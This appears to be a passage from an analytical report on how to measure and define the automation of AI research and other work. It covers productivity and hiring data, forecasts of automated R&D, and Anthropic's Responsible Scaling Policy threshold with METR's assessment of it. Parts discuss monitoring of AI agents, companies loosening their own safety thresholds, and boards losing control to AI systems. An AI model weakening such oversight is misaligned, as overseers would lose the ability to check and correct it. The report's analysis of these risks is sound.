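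If Claude made data analysis instant and nothing else changed, researchers would save 27.6% of their time and could do about 1.4 times as many projects:

1 / (1 − 0.276) ≈ 1.4

That would be a very useful gain, but it would fall far short of automating research. Counting sessions could also understate AI's contribution to ideas. A biologist might get one good hypothesis from a ten-minute chat, then use many sessions over the next month to analyse the data.

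### Hiring

Payroll records show a clearer effect on young workers than on workers as a whole. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) uses data from ADP, which handles pay for one in six American workers. The sample covers 25,000 firms, which employed 4.6 million people when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The Lab ranked more than 730 occupations by how exposed their tasks are to AI and compared their yearly employment growth since then.

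| Workers | Least exposed fifth of occupations | Most exposed fifth of occupations |
|---|---|---|
| All ages | +2.0% | +1.1% |
| Aged 22 to 25 | +2.0% | −3.8% |

At these rates, employment of young workers would have fallen by about 12% in the most exposed occupations and risen by about 7% in the least exposed by April 2026. Workers aged 22 to 25 held only 7.4% of the jobs in the sample, so even a large change in their employment barely affects the total.

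Employers seem to be cutting back on hiring more than laying people off. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. The interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring. Less hiring would affect young workers first, since they are the ones looking for a first job.

Economists still disagree about whether AI caused the fall in junior hiring. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab cites one study in which junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI compared with firms that did not. In Denmark, researchers found a similar pattern by age, but it was unrelated to whether a firm encouraged its staff to use AI. Another team found that remote work could explain the fall.

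The Lab's comparison gives some support to the view that AI is the cause. Young workers did worse in occupations where people hand whole tasks to Claude, but there was no clear pattern in occupations where people mostly work with it. Remote work would have to explain that difference too, and it might if the tasks that are easiest to give to an AI are also the easiest to do from home.

The Lab followed the same firms for five years, which avoids mistaking a change in ADP's customers for a change in employment. But the sample leaves out firms that opened or closed during that time. It would miss a start-up that used AI instead of hiring junior staff, and any older company that the start-up drove out of business.

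### Twelve signs of transformation

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab also tracks twelve national statistics for signs of explosive growth driven by AI, in which machines replace labour so well that building more machines is enough to keep output growing. As of May 2026, seven of the statistics showed no evidence of such a change, three showed mild evidence and two showed strong evidence.

One of the two signs rated strong is the share of national income that goes to owners of capital instead of workers, which would approach 100% if machines did nearly everything. This share was rising long before today's AI and still is, so the strong rating is little evidence of AI's effect. One of the mild signs is computing equipment's share of all business equipment, which fell between 2000 and 2015 and has since returned to about its level in the early 2000s. This shows that companies are buying computers,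 but not that they produce more with them.

Growth in total factor productivity, which would be more direct evidence, shows no break from recent years. Labour productivity growth is also unremarkable. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour in US nonfarm businesses rose by 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026. That is at the low end of the range for the past two years and slightly above the 1.9% average from 1988 to 2022.

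These figures rule out a large effect on productivity so far, but they can't distinguish a small effect from none. Acemoglu's estimate of 0.66% over ten years comes to less than 0.07 percentage points a year, which would be too small to detect amid the normal variation in productivity growth.

### Why the effects take time

A large productivity gain can look small in annual growth figures if it spreads slowly. Suppose AI halved the cost of work that makes up 10% of the economy. By Hulten's theorem, productivity would rise by roughly 5%. If every firm adopted AI within a year, growth would rise from about 2% to 7% that year. If adoption took 20 years, it would add only a quarter of a percentage point a year.

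Firms first have to connect a model to their files and software, and give it access to the customer records it needs without exposing others. Demand for freelancers who can build ChatGPT into software suggests that this takes a lot of skilled labour.

People have to check the work that AI agents produce. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, AI agents directed by staff worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. At that ratio, spending ten minutes checking each hour of an agent's work would fill an employee's whole day. Even non-technical employees would need half their week to read everything their agents produced, so staff have started building tools to monitor the agents. Anthropic found in January 2026 that Claude succeeded less often on tasks that would take a person longer, so checking matters more for those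 tasks.

The companies Anthropic interviewed said their most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising roles and workplaces, which takes longer than buying software. If AI lets a salesperson draft ten contracts a day instead of two, the legal team may still be able to approve only two. The firm then has to hire lawyers, simplify its contracts or let some through without review.

OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) notes that people can keep their jobs even when AI can do most of the work, because some institutions require a human to be accountable and some customers want to deal with a person. Delaware's rule on corporate directors is one such requirement. OpenAI adds that cheaper services can attract enough new customers for employment to grow, so jobs may survive even where firms adopt AI quickly.

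Cost is another limit, especially for valuable work. Developers usually charge by the amount of text a model reads and writes. In Anthropic's data, conversations about building apps used more than three times as much text as the median work conversation, while those that produced an explanation used about a fifth as much as the median. Computing may still be cheap compared with a professional's salary, but the cost rises when a model works for hours or needs several attempts.

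Some of these delays will last longer than others. Better models could do much of the integration themselves and make fewer mistakes that people have to check, but they would not make a legislature or a licensing board act faster. Weak effects may also have causes other than delay. Some test scores overstate what AI can do in real jobs, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab notes that some recent surveys found use of AI at work falling, which a slow start alone would not normally explain.

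### How research could speed up without showing in the data

National statistics are an especially poor guide to research, because discoveries take a long time to raise productivity. If AI had found an excellent battery material in 2026, that year's productivity figures would look the same as if it had not.

The figures also miss much of what happens inside a laboratory. Statisticians generally value a company's in-house research by what it cost, because nobody buys it on a market. A team that made twice as many discoveries on the same budget would therefore appear to have done about the same amount of research.

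Employment data can also miss the automation of AI research. The United States has about 148 million jobs in the occupations that OpenAI analysed. If AI companies employed 10,000 researchers there and replaced all of them, the total would fall by less than 0.01%. Ordinary monthly variation would hide this change, even though it could be the most important one in the economy.

The Economic Index has no separate figures for research inside AI companies, and outsiders can see little of that research. Even so, METR estimated a doubling in pace at Anthropic during a period when national productivity growth barely changed. Weak aggregate effects are good evidence that AI has not yet transformed the economy, but very weak evidence about how much of AI research it has automated. If a company automated most of its research in 2027, its records of experiments and staff time would show the change long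 before national productivity did.

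## How to define the threshold

Someone who defines the automation of consequential work by its effect on the economy would conclude that it had hardly begun by October 2026, while someone who defines it by the pace of research at Anthropic might say AI had already reached the threshold.

The definition of the threshold matters in practice because a change of wording can move a forecast by decades, and because some AI companies have promised extra precautions once their models reach a defined level.

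### What definitions count

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It doesn't specify whether "most" refers to the number of tasks, the number of jobs or the amount employers pay.

Transformative AI is usually defined by its economic effect. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who then led the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined it as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Cotra's 2020 draft report on AI forecasting made this measurable by defining the transition as a tenfold increase in the growth rate of the world economy, from 2–3% a year to 20–30%.

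Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, found that people used "transformative AI" for changes of very different sizes. They proposed three levels. "Narrowly transformative" AI permanently changes one area, such as warfare. "Transformative" AI changes most important parts of life, as electricity did, and "radically transformative" AI matches the industrial revolution in impact. An AI system as important as electricity would therefore be transformative by their definition but not by Karnofsky's. Their definition also includes AI that could have such an effect, whereas Karnofsky's requires the transition to happen.

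A threshold based on research can be reached before the economy responds. In 2021 Karnofsky described a "process for automating scientific and technological advancement", or PASTA, meaning AI that can do everything people now do to speed up science and technology. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) has a narrower version, in which AI systems handle the whole cycle of AI research, from formulating research questions to testing and refining new models. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected* uses a closely related term, "recursive self-improvement", for a model that creates the next model with "little human input".

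### All tasks by 2047, all occupations by 2116

The clearest evidence that wording matters comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024), which reports a late-2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Some respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for all tasks and by 2116 for all occupations.

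A gap of 69 years is hard to justify. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. Laws and customers' preferences can't explain the gap, because both questions were about what machines could do, whether or not anyone used them, and excluded work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

The most likely explanation is that the questions brought different things to mind. Respondents who forecast the automation of all occupations had first considered particular ones, such as surgeon and truck driver, and had thought of one that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just imagined a robot performing surgery may well give a later date than someone thinking about tasks in the abstract.

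The wording also affected the result more than a year of remarkable progress did. In the 2022 survey, the dates were 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations. Over the following year, in which ChatGPT became famous, the forecast for tasks became 13 years earlier and the one for occupations 48 years earlier. Both forecasts are now out of date, but the inconsistency between them still shows why anyone who quotes a date should include its definition.

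### What if the researchers left?

Cotra offers a definition that avoids counting tasks. In an essay on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she imagines that the leading AI company dismisses all its technical staff. If its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%, AI has fully automated AI research. She calls the 25% "pretty arbitrary" and places it on a scale with three milestones:

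- **Adequacy:** machines can make some progress without people, however slowly.
- **Parity:** losing the machines would slow the work more than losing the people.
- **Supremacy:** the work would go faster without people.

Machines have reached supremacy in chess, since a person who helps a chess program only makes it play worse. But machines can also contribute an enormous amount to a field without being able to run it. In farming, they have not reached adequacy. Harvests would probably fall by well over 90% without modern machinery, but there would be no harvest at all without people to operate it.

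METR's figures for Anthropic imply that removing the AI would lower the company's pace of AI research from 2 times its old level to 1.2 times, a loss of 40%. In her essay, Cotra thought that AI agents left without researchers would probably get stuck and that progress would stop within weeks, a loss of nearly 100%. On those numbers, Anthropic was still well short of parity when its pace had doubled, because losing its researchers would have slowed it far more than losing the AI. The 40% may be too low, since a company that relied on AI would struggle if the AI were suddenly removed. The figure of nearly 100% is also uncertain, and Cotra said she wouldn't be shocked to learn that AI had already reached adequacy.

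Nobody is likely to test directly whether AI can do research alone, because a company whose AI could barely do so would have no reason to dismiss its researchers. The company could instead let AI run one project without people for a few months and compare it with similar projects, though even that project would benefit from ideas and tools that people elsewhere in the company had produced.

The result would also depend on how long the test lasted. In the first week, AI agents could run experiments the researchers had already planned. Over a year, they would also have to choose new research directions. A 10% loss after a week could become an 80% loss after a year, but Cotra's definition does not specify a period.

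### Newer forecasts

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses a similar test for parity in programming. AI becomes an "Automated Coder" when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. In the next update, delayed until mid-year, the group shortened its timelines only slightly.

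The November update by Lifland and colleagues was a much larger change. They forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, when previously even the forecaster who expected one soonest had given only a 50% chance of it before 2029. Lifland and colleagues also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Others have given dates for automated research. In May, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance that AI will be capable of fully autonomous R&D by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to X-Risk Daily's *Anthropic co-founder predicts 60%+ chance of fully automated AI R&D* (2026). In November, Mowshowitz quoted Benjamin Todd's estimate, extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data, that Claude would be leading research there by mid-2027 and could plausibly be close to automating it fully by the end of that year.

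| Forecaster | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues' respondents, 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 50% by 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues' respondents, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 50% by 2116 |
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | A company would give up its software engineers before its coding AI | 50% by mid-2028 |
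| Clark, May 2026 | AI can do R&D fully autonomously | Over 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Todd, November 2026 | AI does nearly all research at Anthropic | Plausible by the end of 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI researchers surpass the best human ones | Probably in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028 |

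The 2026 forecasts differ more than they appear to. A company could reach Kokotajlo's milestone while people still chose every experiment, but Clark's would require AI to choose them. In Todd's extrapolation, AI would do nearly all of a company's research, but the company could still depend on a few people for the rest.

Wording explains only part of the difference from 2023. AI has also improved enormously, and the newer forecasts come from a few people who follow AI research closely, not from thousands of researchers. But definitions matter more as the expected date gets closer. Cotra argues that for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, a different definition can easily double or triple the forecast time. She expected adequacy in AI research within a couple of years, parity a couple of years after that and supremacy within another year. A reader who took any one of those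 milestones as "automated research" could be off by about three years.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, ties commitments to a definition of this kind. Its threshold covers automated R&D in fields where fast progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. For now Anthropic evaluates only AI research, partly because that is easier to assess.

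Under the version in force since July 8, 2026, Anthropic's models reach the threshold if they meet either of two conditions. One is that they could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers", at no more than five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has several parts:

- Anthropic observes or expects "double the rate of progress" in the overall capabilities of AI.
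- The pace is double both what Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest it sustained, over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed significantly.
- The automation of research or engineering is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the doubling.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the rate, the gain in a year would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

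Doubling researchers' productivity would achieve much less. Under the assumptions used earlier for Anthropic's coding gains, it would speed up software progress by about 50% and the overall improvement of models by about 23%.

The February 2026 version of the policy did not make this distinction. It referred to compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year", which readers pointed out was ambiguous. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it meant overall progress, not researchers' productivity. If it had meant productivity, the company might already have passed the threshold, since heavy users on its staff had reported a median multiplier of 2 in November 2025.

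| Date | Change to the threshold |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | AI can fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, or progress reaches twice its 2018–2024 average |
| March 2025 | These become two separate thresholds |
| February 2026 | A rewritten policy refers to two years of progress in one |
| April 2026 | "Progress" means the overall capabilities of AI |
| July 2026 | A steady or slowing pace does not count, even if it would be far slower without AI |

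The October 2024 wording, quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, set a much lower bar, replacing an entry-level researcher rather than a whole research staff. In February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its lower threshold, but said that confidently ruling that out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

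The July change also has a reasonable explanation. Suppose discoveries became harder so quickly that AI only kept progress at its old pace. AI would then be essential, but there would be no sign of a runaway loop, which the threshold is meant to detect. Anthropic admits this has "proven difficult to operationalize".

A company that writes its own threshold can also change it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects AI companies to redefine a threshold, or find some other way around it, if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He accepts that rules sometimes need loosening but wants a much higher bar for doing so, particularly when a model is about to cross the threshold. The threshold matters because Anthropic plans to have unusually strong security and near-complete monitoring of its AI development in place by the time it gets there. Anthropic has also promised to delay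 development as needed if it has a model that crosses the threshold, has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and cannot yet make a strong case that the risk is contained.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report concluded that the company's models as of July 15 could not replace its research staff. Part of the evidence was CoBench, an internal test in which a model must find the root cause of problems Anthropic has already solved. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's most capable internal model scored 62.8%, and the company thought a model that could fully replace its researchers would score about 85%.

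That benchmark fits the first condition only loosely, because somebody at Anthropic had already noticed each problem and decided it was worth solving. A model could score 85% and still be poor at choosing what to work on, a common weakness in the tests of research judgement described earlier.

The public report described acceleration as "not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version's central estimate was just below 2. Brinsa adds that the company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a factor above 2 plausible.

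These statements are compatible, because a small error can put such an estimate on either side of the threshold. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one leading indicator. If that were the best overall estimate and its standard error were 0.3, the chance that the true figure exceeded 2 would be about 46%, so "not yet" would be only slightly more likely to be correct than "yes". METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

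METR thought the July models had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold, but it agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Anthropic's report describes the doubling as a potential early warning, not as evidence that the danger has arrived, so a company can cross that threshold while the immediate risk remains low. After reading METR's assessment, Cotra went further and wrote, in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, that the company seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

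METR's doubling does not establish whether the policy's threshold has been met, because METR's baseline differs slightly from the policy's. METR compared recent progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, but the policy also requires a comparison with the fastest sustained stretch before AI contributed much. If progress in that stretch was 20% faster than METR's baseline, double METR's baseline would be only 1.67 times the relevant pace. But AI may have contributed a little during METR's baseline period, which would make the true acceleration larger.

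Which two rates the factor of 2 compares also matters. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) describes the August claim as comparing research with AI to research without it, while the policy compares the current pace with a past one. Suppose discoveries have become harder, so that progress without AI would be only 0.7 times its old rate. AI that doubled this would bring the pace to 1.4 times the old rate, which is a doubling in Benzinga's sense but well short of the policy's threshold.

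The baseline affects the more extreme scenario too. The main concern in the August report is that AI research could compound until effective computing power, which combines more computing with better algorithms, grows between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold in a year. A thousandfold gain would take a little over three years at 9-fold a year, but less than two at about 35-fold, which was Anthropic's 2024 estimate of the historical average. The bottom of the range Anthropic now considers extreme is therefore about what it meant in 2024 by a doubling of the rate of progress.

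METR had already raised a broader problem in its review of the February risk report. Anthropic's argument focused on whether AI could fully automate research, and METR objected that it overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before that point. The events of 2026 support this objection, because Anthropic's pace probably doubled while people still directed the most important work. A threshold that required AI to fully replace people would have given no warning of this.

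### Choices that every definition makes

Measuring what share of research AI can do requires deciding how to weight the tasks. Suppose a researcher spends 36 hours a week coding, analysing data and writing, and four hours choosing projects. An AI system that did everything except choose projects would have automated 90% of the hours. If bad choices made the other 36 hours useless, the share would be much lower when tasks were weighted by importance. Cotra avoids weights by imagining that the people leave, so any essential task that AI can't do would stop the work.

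Weighting tasks by pay creates another difficulty, because pay changes as machines spread. A machine that could do all farm work would have done most economically valuable work when farming made up most of the economy, but it would do less than 1% today. If AI made most current work very cheap, people could earn most of their income from whatever was left, and AI would never do "most economically valuable work" at the prices of the time. A definition can avoid this by using a fixed list of the work done in a particular year, but then it leaves out new kinds of work.

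A threshold defined by what a model "can do" also needs a success rate. In the earlier example based on METR's tests, requiring 80% success instead of 50% cut the length of task a model could do from 27 hours to about seven. Measuring the pace of research accounts for at least some errors automatically, because a team that follows wrong results makes less progress.

A threshold can be reached years earlier or later depending on how much the AI is allowed to cost. The survey by Grace and colleagues required machines to be cheaper than people, while Anthropic allows them to cost five times as much. If employing a researcher costs $1 million a year, AI that costs $5 million could meet Anthropic's condition even though the company would have no financial reason to use it. Anthropic's condition is sensible for an early warning, because the price of a given level of AI ability has tended to fall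 quickly, but it would be a poor way to predict layoffs.

Some human supervision may remain for a long time, and definitions rarely state how much they allow. Suppose five people direct AI systems that do the work of 500 researchers. A definition that permits "little human input" would probably count this as automation, since AI has taken over 99% of the labour. But if the AI could not continue without those five people, it would not even have reached adequacy on Cotra's scale.

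Whether a definition includes physical work can make an even bigger difference. A model can design and run most AI experiments on existing chips, but someone has to build new chips, factories and power stations. Cotra therefore has separate milestones for AI research and "AI production", which covers all of that. Karnofsky's PASTA covers science in general, so it would presumably need to run laboratories or direct people who do. The definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter doesn't exclude physical work, although people often discuss AGI as if it did.

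Finally, a definition can require that AI be able to do the work or that people actually let it do the work. The 2023 survey asked only about ability. A threshold based on ability gives the earliest warning, but people can dispute whether it has been met because nobody has seen the system do the job. One based on economic growth is harder to dispute but is met late. Anthropic's policy mixes the two, because its models need only be able to replace the staff, while acceleration can be either observed or expected.

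### One system, four verdicts

Imagine an AI system at a leading AI company in 2028, with these effects:

- The company's models improve 2.5 times as fast as in its best stretch before AI helped. AI caused most of the increase, and the pace is still rising.
- If the technical staff left, the pace would fall by 60%, because people still choose the projects and catch misleading results.
- The system can do 70% of office work, weighted by pay, better and more cheaply than people. It can do no physical work.
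- World economic growth has risen from 3% to 4% a year.

| Definition | Has AI reached it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter: most economically valuable work | No, unless only office work counts | If office work is a third of the economy, 70% of it is about 23% of all work |
| Transformative AI: tenfold growth | No | Growth has risen by only a third |
| Anthropic's "dramatic acceleration" | Yes | The pace has more than doubled, mainly because of AI |
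| Cotra's test: dismiss the technical staff | No | The company would lose 60% of its pace, not less than 25% |

A government using Anthropic's definition would see a warning where one using only the economic definition would see little reason to act. The two could disagree about whether AI had automated research even if they agreed on every fact about the system.

The system is also more capable than its failure on Cotra's test suggests. Without people, the company would keep 40% of its pace of 2.5, which is a pace of 1, so the AI alone would match the human researchers in their best years without AI. Whether it could "fully substitute" for the staff, as Anthropic's other condition requires, would depend on whether it was compared with what people once achieved alone or with what they now achieve with AI.

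Suppose a year later the company can't get enough chips, and its pace drops to 1.5 times the old record. The AI has also become much better at choosing projects, so dismissing the staff would slow research by only 20%. The company now passes Cotra's test but no longer meets the condition for dramatic acceleration, even though AI does more of the research than before.

Anthropic was therefore right to include a condition about replacing people as well as one about speed, though a 20% loss might still not count as full substitution. It makes sense for an early-warning policy to trigger action when either condition is met. Forecasts are better with a separate date for each milestone, because a single date for "automated AI research" would hide the difference between them.

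### Should research and corporate decisions have separate thresholds?

The case for a single threshold is that research and corporate decisions both depend on choosing well among uncertain options. An AI system that could pick the best research programme might also be good at deciding which factory to build. Leaders of AI companies also make both kinds of decision when they divide a limited number of chips between experiments and paying customers.

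Existing definitions of automated research leave out most corporate decisions. In Cotra's test, a company dismisses its technical staff but keeps everyone else, including the executives who raise money, buy chips and decide which products to sell. A company could pass while people still made all of those choices. Corporate strategy also lacks benchmarks comparable to those that measure the pace of AI research.

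Cotra's scale could still work for management. Andon Market, the AI-run shop in San Francisco, might count as barely adequate because it stayed open for months, though it is unclear how much of the managing the AI did. Parity would mean the owners would rather lose their human managers than the AI. At supremacy, the business would do better if people stopped reviewing the AI's decisions entirely.

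Boards of directors need a different test. Delaware requires directors to be human, so a threshold based on formal replacement would never be met there unless that rule changed. A more useful test would measure whether directors still exercise control, for instance by using the flawed proposals suggested earlier. A loss of control would be concerning even if the AI were a mediocre strategist, so a threshold for corporate control should not depend on ability alone.

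The precautions differ as well. A company whose AI has doubled the pace of AI research may need tighter security and closer monitoring of its models. If a company's board has stopped making real decisions, the company needs directors who can understand and reject what the AI proposes.

Research may need several thresholds, because a single figure for "automated R&D" would be too low for AI research and too high for drug development. For its August report, Anthropic also asked people in other fields how much AI was helping. Mowshowitz reports that one interviewee estimated a speed-up of about 10% in robotics research, and that estimates for biotechnology suggested little effect on development times because of physical bottlenecks. These are only a few opinions, but the estimated gains are far below the near-doubling in AI research at Anthropic.

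Separate thresholds create more definitions to argue over and give a company more chances to pick the one it hasn't reached. Companies could limit this by publishing their estimates for every threshold on a fixed schedule, with uncertainty ranges. If good judgement in research carries over to business, AI will reach the thresholds at about the same time, and keeping them separate will have done little harm.
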